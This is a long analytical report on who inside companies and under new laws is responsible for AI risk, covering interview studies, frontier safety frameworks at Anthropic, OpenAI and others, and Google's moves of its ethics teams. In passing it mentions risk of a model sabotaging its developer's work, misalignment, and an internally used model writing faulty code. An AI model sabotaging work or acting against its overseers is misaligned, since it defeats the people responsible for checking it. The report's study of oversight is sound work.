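Ethics workers also persuaded product teams by presenting problems as matters of legal compliance or product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because concerns that fit neither description tend to be left out. A wrong dose is plainly a defect, so an ethics team could probably get it fixed. It would have more trouble with a chatbot that lonely users come to depend on, because their long conversations might look like success. Under the drift hypothesis, this kind of narrowing comes from the team that signs off, but here ethics workers did it themselves to win over people with more power.

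### How a mandate erodes

A team can keep its name and task but lose the means to do its work. Reorganisations do this by breaking up relationships, and an unpredictable role can have a similar effect. An applied scientist at a company with fairly established practices told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams had involved the scientist's team at different stages of recent projects, with different levels of access and resources each time. Staff who must renegotiate their role for each product have less time to test the product. They also may not be able to tell whether their access is shrinking, because they have no normal level to compare it with.

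Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020. Ahlawat and colleagues included people who had stopped doing this work within the previous three years, because layoffs and turnover were so common. When an ethics worker who relied on trust and persuasion leaves, the team probably loses much of its influence, since her successor doesn't inherit her relationships.

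*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working in the industry. Many of those studies describe small teams that had to fit their tests into schedules and budgets set by product teams. People in several studies worried that their reviews were turning into box-ticking because they had no time for thorough ones. A company could therefore weaken a compulsory review by giving the reviewer too little time, for example two days to test a chatbot that needs two months of testing.

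### Departments that decline the work

*Trust and Transparency in AI* is based on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Most did not specialise in responsible AI but worked in security, data analysis, marketing, customer support and similar jobs, at companies that already relied on AI. Some interviewees said that departments saw AI compliance as administration that distracted them from their main work. These interviewees said that departments did not want to be responsible for it and thought another department should make sure they complied.

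Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Three described AI councils or steering committees, which some companies had formed to bring departments together. *Trust and Transparency in AI* also reports that staff in security and data analysis talked about weaknesses in the systems, while those in marketing and business development tended to see accountability as a matter for outside suppliers or the compliance department.

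This is direct evidence that teams avoid the work, as Power would expect, but they mainly wanted to avoid compliance paperwork. A data science team might be happy to test the chatbot's medical answers and still refuse to maintain the documents. If the drift hypothesis is right, the documents should end up with whoever needs them to approve a release, probably the compliance department. The interviews show departments pushing the work toward compliance, but not whether compliance accepted it.

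Some of the 15 interviewees also described approvals that meant little. Bonuses often depended on company goals such as getting a system certified, so employees had a financial reason to get it passed. Outside auditors sometimes discussed their findings with a company before writing the official report, which gave the company a chance to influence the report. Some of what the interviewees described concerned ISO 27001, an older information security standard, so the problem is not limited to AI. It resembles decoupling, except that some interviewees thought people had a financial reason to lie.

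Engineers can also avoid responsibility because each of them builds only one part of a system, and modern AI products combine many components from different teams and companies. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed engineers about this for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the engineers took responsibility for the components they controlled and might overlook harm elsewhere in the chain. For example, one engineer could answer for a medical chatbot's language model and another for its database of medicines, while nobody checked whether the two together gave a safe dose. This is close to what Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility.

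Other studies found that engineers assigned responsibility to others. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that developers left the main responsibility to the user, however responsible they were themselves. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Orr and Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners from companies, public bodies and universities. The practitioners tended to let policymakers and organisations decide what was ethical. They could not recite their organisations' ethics codes but were sure that their organisations upheld them.

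Direct observation supports some of this. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a technology organisation that wanted to introduce responsible AI practices. The researchers spent part of 2023 there and sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight meetings of project teams and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that the bigger problem was that practitioners were disconnected from these tools and resisted using them. The study covers only one organisation, but the researchers saw the resistance themselves rather than relying on the governance team's complaints.

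*No One to Blame* (2026) draws the strong conclusion from such research that when several roles or teams share responsibility, accountability can become so diluted that nobody in the organisation is answerable for a harm. This is the rival explanation, in which responsibility settles nowhere. But the paper cites Widder and Nafus in support, so it should not count as separate evidence. It is also hard to tell from the interviews whether responsibility would stay diluted after a serious accident, when a chief executive or a court would be looking for somebody to blame.

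### More formal since 2023

Many of these interviews took place before companies had much experience with generative AI. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published up to August 2025 and found that the work has become more formal. In the early studies, fairness testing usually depended on a few enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. Since 2023, more interviewees have described specialist jobs, regular tests, compulsory checklists and oversight committees. In some companies, good documentation now counts toward employees' performance targets, which might have helped the volunteers Rakova and colleagues interviewed.

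Part of this change could reflect who was interviewed. As companies create more specialist jobs, researchers can interview more specialists, who describe more specialist work. One study in the review, by Vaast, avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought people in general had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Their answers support a real change in attitudes, though not necessarily in who can stop a launch.

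More than 120 of the 161 studies still report that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. A few of the studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where laws on privacy or discrimination already apply. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. If the drift hypothesis were right about work, the requirement should have drawn people and money to whoever had to meet it, but in these cases it mostly didn't.

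Deng and colleagues found that staff could often win support by pointing to existing or expected laws, especially in companies with established legal and compliance departments. This finding fits the drift hypothesis and the legal liability explanation equally well.

### Drift, power or no owner

Product managers are the hardest case for the drift hypothesis. In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, they largely decided whether there was time to fix a problem before a launch. If that decision counts as a sign-off, ethics work should have shifted toward them. Instead, some product teams treated it as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the ethics workers, even when only the product team properly understood the model. One could reply that control over the schedule is not a recorded approval, but the hypothesis would then apply only to companies with a formal approval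 process, which most of these interviewees said their companies lacked for AI ethics.

A few interviewees did describe a compulsory assessment at the start of a project, which sent sensitive uses of AI to a committee for approval, and they generally liked it. Their companies would be the best places to test the hypothesis. Researchers could ask whether the committee's members began to run tests themselves or went on relying on the ethics team, and whom executives blamed when an approved product caused harm.

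The idea that nobody ends up responsible for AI risk fits the interviews better, particularly the earlier ones. It explains why people asked whose job this was, and why departments later wanted somebody else to handle compliance. But it leaves out the volunteers, who took on the work because they cared about it and became its de facto owners with almost no mandate.

Randstad's legal and data protection department also became responsible for AI by raising the problem first. None of the rivals to the drift hypothesis fully explains this. Expertise is the closest explanation, but some volunteers had to learn the subject as they went, and experts could avoid the job by staying quiet.

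### Who did not talk

Employers make this research difficult. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) did not ask participants where they worked, and promised to paraphrase everything and destroy the recordings. These precautions persuade people to talk, but they prevent anyone from comparing two accounts of the same launch.

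The people who give interviews are mostly those with a grievance. Someone whose job is to object will remember the objections that colleagues ignored, while a product manager might remember the same advice as late, vague or wrong. Successes are also harder to see because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch. An ethics worker may therefore be unable to mention her greatest achievement.

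The choice of interviewees matters even more for the drift hypothesis. Ahlawat and colleagues left out legal and policy teams because they wanted to study the people closest to the product. Rakova and colleagues included three people in legal roles, but all three already worked on responsible AI. Hardly anyone has asked ordinary product lawyers whether they have become responsible for more and more AI risks since they began signing off on chatbots.

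Interview research on AI ethics and safety work misses most of the people with sign-off authority. Larger numbers would not solve this, because many studies with similar samples can all miss the same people. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia.

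Published interviews also contain very little about frontier safety teams, which test the most capable models for severe risks. The nearest study is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), whose participants included seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies. They gave interviews in August and September 2025, so researchers can reach people like them. But the interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, not who could stop a release.

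This gap is especially serious for models that a company uses internally before release or never releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, and cites researchers who suspect that internal controls may be largely absent. An unreleased model could do damage, for example by writing faulty code into the company's own systems. If nobody has to approve its internal use, responsibility can't pass to the person who signs off, because there is no such person.

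## What company frameworks and laws say about who decides

Researchers have seldom interviewed the people who approve AI releases, but the developers of the most capable models publish documents that identify some of these people. The main documents are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it tests its models for severe risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and how it decides whether to release each model. Most of these frameworks are much clearer about how the company reaches a release decision than about who owns the risk.

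### Twelve frameworks compared

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the organisation SaferAI graded twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100 percent if it treated it in exemplary depth. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them.

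Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. A developer that copied the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between the best provisions and the median was widest in governance, where they scored 75 and 20 percent. SaferAI suggests that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to invent methods for analysing AI risks. If so, companies can name their risk owners without waiting for scientific advances.

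| What SaferAI looked for | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft 75%, NVIDIA and Anthropic 50% | Nine of twelve at 25% or below |
| Management risk committee | G42 90%, Meta 25% | Nearly all others 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Eight at 0% |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon 75% | xAI and Cohere 10% |
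| Advisory committee | OpenAI 90% | Anthropic 10% |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | Seven at 0% |
| Board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Nine at 10% or below |

Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50 percent for their rules on whether to proceed, but only three scored that well for naming risk owners. xAI got 25 percent for ownership, and seven developers got 10 percent or less. On paper, many developers have a defined approval but no clearly defined owner, as the drift hypothesis describes. The scores do not show whether responsibility then moves to the approver.

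G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had the only fully described risk committee. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs a product. At Amazon, by contrast, when a model exceeds one of the company's danger thresholds, the testers report this to the senior vice president whose team built the model, as well as to the chief security officer and legal counsel.

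SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's high mark for its committee deserves some caution. A company can also score well by describing a process, even if the process is poor or the company doesn't follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Other companies may do more than they publish.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

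A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Risk Report, which the company promises to publish every three to six months. It covers all publicly deployed models and some that only Anthropic's staff use.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a report. Other staff comment on it, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts for their views. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

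In ordinary cases, the board and the Trust therefore learn of a decision after two executives have made it. But both must approve the report when the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. Either body can then block a decision based on the argument that a company under commercial pressure would find most tempting.

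The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusual collection of duties. The officer

- proposes changes to the policy and interprets it when its meaning is unclear
- approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models
- reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy
- oversees how the company carries the policy out, including whether it provides enough resources
- receives reports that somebody has broken the policy.

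The July version of the policy still leaves it unclear whether the officer belongs to the first or the second of the three lines of defence. Schuett treats approving releases as first-line work, while overseeing compliance is usually second-line work, and the officer does both. Anthropic has added some protection against this conflict. Staff can report a breach to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and a board member must also receive any complaint about the officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

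The chief executive answers for Anthropic's commercial success as well as its safety. The officer may also have a large stake in that success. Around the time the policy was revised in October 2024, the website AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, had taken the role. A co-founder is harder to ignore than the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, and he probably has the standing to get a model changed. But he is less independent than Facebook's privacy compliance officers, whom only a board committee could remove, because Anthropic's description of his role includes no such protection.

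The two signers also have more discretion than before. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following by itself. Each Risk Report must instead explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. Signers now have to defend a judgement rather than point to a rule, so their signatures matter more if something goes wrong.

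Outside scrutiny has also increased. In April, the Trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026).

Models that Anthropic uses only internally get less advance scrutiny from outsiders. If such a model poses significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this. A later Risk Report must also consider whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable, though the model may have been writing the company's code for months by then.

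### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, a Safeguards Report on how the company will limit the danger. The framework does not specify which team writes these reports. The 2023 version set up a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether that team survived a reorganisation in July 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

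Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose better ones. It also approves OpenAI's accounts of how a model might cause severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

The group cannot block a release. The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person can also act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair. When Allan McDonald refused to sign, Morton Thiokol had to find another signer. OpenAI's chief executive would not need one, because the framework does not require the group's agreement.

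The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions. The board's power to overrule is more explicit than the one Anthropic gives its board in ordinary cases, but it is useful only if the committee hears of a disagreement in time. NASA's senior officials did not hear of the disagreement over the Challenger launch until after it had happened.

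At both companies, the person who signs can also order more testing, pay for better safeguards or delay the launch. This avoids the drift hypothesis's worst case, an approver who cannot reduce the risk, but it also makes the companies poor tests of the hypothesis. If a chief executive ends up answering for a harmful model, it could be because they signed, because of the power of their office or because chief executives usually answer for disasters.

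A better test would be whether anyone blames the Safety Advisory Group for a release that it could only advise on. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, hints at how staff see the group's role. They addressed it to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, writing that "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. They were asking these bodies for help, though, not blaming them for a release.

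OpenAI's arrangements may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an aspiration and said the company was still working on a framework for them. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any further large training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. That would put an approval long before release, while the model is easier to change.

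### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

SaferAI's 2025 assessment gives a less detailed picture of the other three companies.

Google DeepMind referred to safety cases and scored at least 50 percent for its decision rules, but only 12 percent for governance overall. It assigned reviews of changes to its framework to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", but SaferAI could not tell whether these bodies had an advisory or an oversight role. The framework had no executive risk officer or management risk committee, so it gave little indication of who signs off, who could overrule that person or whether that person also runs a product. Outside experts could only advise on decisions about safeguards, and consulting them was optional.

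Microsoft scored highest for ownership because it delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. They have both accountability and authority, as the International Organization for Standardization's definition of a risk owner assumes, but they may also be responsible for sales. Microsoft also has a chief responsible AI officer, but SaferAI found that officer's duties unclear. Internal auditors cover the framework as part of their wider work, and may check only that staff followed procedures.

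Meta said a leadership team makes decisions, with input from leaders in several disciplines and from outside experts "where relevant". SaferAI found no one explicitly assigned to challenge that team and no internal audit. Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list. The leadership team could therefore let a dangerous model proceed by arguing that a competitor's model already makes the same catastrophe possible.

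Anthropic and OpenAI make similar allowances for competitors, but with different checks. Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, but it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. OpenAI's conditions do not require a second person to sign off.

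### What the laws require

According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The laws differ in how much they regulate a company's internal workings.

The AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the AI Office. The code sets out roles, and each company chooses who fills them. Research and product executives own the risks, a separate executive monitors them, a board committee or independent body normally provides oversight, and an internal audit function normally provides assurance.

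Under the code, the owner of a risk is therefore also meant to answer for the product's success. The reasoning is the same as in the three lines model, because the person who profits from a launch also has the means to make it safer. Under the drift hypothesis, the heads of research and product could treat the risk as the monitoring executive's problem if that executive also had to sign each release. A company could avoid this by requiring the owner to sign and giving the monitor a right to object.

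California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, puts its duties on the company. It requires large developers to publish a framework covering their technical and organisational protocols, including for models they use only internally. According to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), frontier developers in California must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which does not make the reports public. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI considers it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

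This penalty could discourage companies from naming a decision-maker. If a developer promises that a particular officer will approve every release, skipping that approval once could be a violation. A promise that "appropriate" people will review the release is much harder to break. SaferAI acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argues that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability.

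New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on developers. A fine under either state's law would fall on the company, and under the arrangements described above, its executives would decide who inside the company had failed.

In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and under the EU code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, one subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for compliance in the EU and another, OpenAI OpCo LLC, for compliance in California. A regulator can tell from these names which company to fine, but not which executive approved a model.

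Blockport also reports that the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to the new document. The general counsel has no named role in release decisions under the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI's lawyers gain influence over releases as these laws take effect, while the chief executive keeps sign-off authority, legal liability would explain the shift better than drift.

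The two documents also define serious harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Neither would cover a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of painkillers to one user. A developer can therefore have a detailed framework, name its decision-makers and satisfy these laws, and still have no one clearly responsible for the harms its products are most likely to cause.

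### What the largest companies acknowledge

Most companies that use AI have no frontier framework. Saeri and colleagues examined 539 public documents from 200 companies to find out which AI risks they recognise. The sample contained the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model searched the documents for statements acknowledging any of 24 AI risks, and people checked its classifications.

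Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Discrimination was the risk acknowledged most often, by 41 percent of the top 100. None of the top 100 acknowledged that competition between developers might lead them to neglect safety, although experts ranked this among the most severe risks.

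The researchers then compared these statements with the judgements of 272 experts, who had rated how responsible each type of company was for addressing each risk. The experts considered a company's obligation to act, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. The researchers found no apparent relationship between these ratings and the risks that companies acknowledged. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Companies that deploy AI received one of their highest responsibility ratings for the risks of several AI systems interacting, but only about 1 percent of these companies mentioned those risks.

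Companies did tend to acknowledge risks to which their own industry was vulnerable. The chance that a company acknowledged a risk rose by about seven percentage points for each extra point of vulnerability on a five-point scale. Companies seem to report what could hurt them more readily than the harm they could do to others, a pattern Power would recognise.

The null result for responsibility is weaker than it sounds. Experts gave companies that deploy AI average ratings between 3.7 and 4.7 out of 5 for every risk, a range so narrow that a relationship would be hard to detect. They also rated types of company rather than individual companies, so the study cannot show whether a bank with an unusually large AI programme acknowledges more than other banks. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it. A company may also manage a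 risk carefully without mentioning it in public.

Seventy-one of the top 100 companies described some measure to reduce AI risks, but they seldom said which particular risk a measure was meant to reduce. Without that information, an outsider cannot ask who is responsible for making the measure work.

### Whether a signer has ever refused

A named role matters most when its holder wants to stop a release that colleagues support. Such cases are hard to see in published documents. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, cover models the company has deployed, so a model that the Responsible Scaling Officer refused to approve might never appear in one.

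There is better evidence that frameworks lead companies to do extra work. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like, and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

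The highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical", and the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach that level in cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release. Constantin had reported in August that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. An adviser could recommend accepting that overhead, but only somebody who controlled the budget could approve it.

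Astra is a recorded case of conditions being attached to a release under a framework, which is different from a person refusing a release. The announcement was made in the company's name, so it doesn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group pressed for the Critical rating or whether the chief executive resisted it. OpenAI's files might, because the company promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations. Comparing those recommendations with the chief executive's decisions would show how often the advice changed a release.

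## How responsible AI teams at Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta were moved and closed

A framework may name the executive who approves a release, but that executive relies on other people to find the product's problems. At Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, many of those people worked in responsible AI teams, and all four companies moved, split or closed such teams between 2019 and 2026. Most of the teams could only advise. Mandatory pre-launch reviews generally outlasted the advisory teams, although the reviewers often didn't stay in their roles.

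### Google's outside council and its ethics researchers

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google responded by publishing its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Jen Gennai founded the Responsible Innovation team that year to put the principles into practice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Her team, which included ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, made the first assessment of each project. Senior experts advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases, 9to5Google reported.

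In March 2019 Google also announced an outside advisory council of eight people, including academics and a former diplomat, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it. The council had no power over products and had not yet met, so it left no work for anyone to take over.

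Google Research's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, studied the harms of AI and published papers about them. The team had no power to block a product, and Google could stop it from publishing a paper. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of copying confidential files out of the company.

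That same month, Google put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, the engineer Marian Croak. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described the move as an attempt to stabilise the teams. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* called the new group a centre of expertise. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the Ethical AI staff had come to regard as an ally, resigned in April. In response to the criticism, a Google spokesman said that hundreds of people at the company worked on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in a year, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

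Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) lists changes the company made after "a prominent researcher left". Google made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, and had personnel specialists examine some sensitive departures. These changes might have prevented the dispute with Gebru, but they didn't give researchers more say over products.

### Google's reviewers

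Gennai's reviewers had more influence on products than the researchers did. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes their review of Parti and Imagen, two text-to-image models. The reviewers pointed out that people could use the models for deepfakes, violent images and pornography, and Google stopped both models from drawing people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried them were disappointed, particularly because other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing classifier could recognise the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow images of people without realistic faces, but decided not to release Imagen to the public that year.

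Google chose this example itself and is unlikely to have picked a failure. Still, Google disclosed a restriction, who asked for it and the evidence that later led to its loosening, which is more than most companies publish. In 2023 Google weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and agreed to make the technology available with filters and strict testing.

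It is less clear whether a project could skip the review. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says a team "can request" one before launch, but its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) says the company reviewed all its generative AI projects. The number of reviews more than doubled that year, to over 500.

In 2022 Google moved its reviewers, the Responsible Innovation team, into its Office of Compliance and Integrity to centralise governance across its products. A year later it was merging AI reviews into its general system for managing business risks, citing scale and the need to comply with new rules in the United States and the European Union. This is absorption, the transfer of an ethics team's work into another function, and it brought the work closer to the company's existing approvals. Both the drift hypothesis and the legal liability explanation predict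 such a move, and Google's stated reasons fit the legal liability explanation at least as well as the drift hypothesis.

The team did not stay in compliance for long. In *Google Splits Up a Key AI Watchdog* (2024), Wired's Paresh Dave reported that Gennai was leaving her post and some of her reviewers were moving to Trust and Safety, the department that handles abuse and harmful content. The reviews continued under other managers.

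### Into DeepMind and out again

In 2023 Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, its London laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that the Responsible AI team remained in Google Research, under James Manyika. The people studying AI's harms were now in a different unit from most of the people building the largest models.

In April 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo, *Building for our AI future*, that responsible AI teams in Research would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said the changes would create clearer accountability and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users. Google was also standardising launch requirements for AI features.

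Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* connects the announcement to an incident earlier that year, when Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images of people and the company switched the feature off. Pichai had called the results "completely unacceptable". But in his memo he gave other reasons for the reorganisation, and Google was moving model developers from Research to DeepMind at the same time, so the responsible AI staff may simply have followed them.

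DeepMind had its own ways of judging risk. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility, compares projects with the AI Principles and advises the teams running them, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. A separate Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Products built on the models go through other reviews. Moving into DeepMind therefore brought responsible AI staff closer to the people who approve models, but did not in itself give them a vote.

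Companies could also change the principles these teams applied. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, so its reviewers could no longer cite that pledge when objecting to a weapons project.

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up running the laboratory. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu was taking over Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and would report directly to Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind engineers said the rest of Google was gradually absorbing the laboratory. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

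A few weeks later, Google decided to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studying how chatbots affect users.

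According to Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the Journal obtained an internal email and message board discussions in which members of the team objected. They feared losing independence and the ability to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to study. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

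Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". If the move works as Google says, the team will advise DeepMind from outside. Google did not say the team would gain any power to stop a release.

### Access to model builders or independence from them

Google presented both moves as improvements to safety, although the first brought responsibility staff closer to the developers and the second moved them further away. Its reasons for each move have some merit.

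Weapons testing is the clearest example of why testers need access to models and their developers. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a nerve agent, a tester needs an early version, preferably without the filters customers will get, and needs to know what the developers have changed since the last version. If she hears over lunch that they have added a large collection of chemistry papers to the training data, she can test for the effect that week. If she works in another division, she may not learn about the papers until the model is finished, when fixing it would delay the launch. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often had this problem, and reorganisations made it worse.

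The case for independence starts with the pressure on a tester whose boss is also responsible for the product. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for building Gemini and for the app that millions of people use it through, and Nolan reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August. A tester under him who finds a problem is asking her own boss to miss another. He may well agree, but she will know he would prefer to hear that the model is ready. Robert Lund faced similar pressure from his superior at Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch. The separate monitoring executive in the European Union's code of practice is meant to reduce this pressure.

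Global affairs is likewise outside the product organisation. Its executives are not responsible for shipping Gemini but must explain Google's conduct to governments, so they have a reason to want bad news early. They might also be better placed than a laboratory to apply one standard across all of Google's products.

But lobbying creates a different conflict of interest. An executive trying to persuade legislators that strict rules are unnecessary would not welcome a study showing that Gemini makes some users' delusions worse. She might delay the study or soften its wording, and she would have less technical knowledge than a laboratory director for judging whether it was right. The team's members expected to lose independence as well as access.

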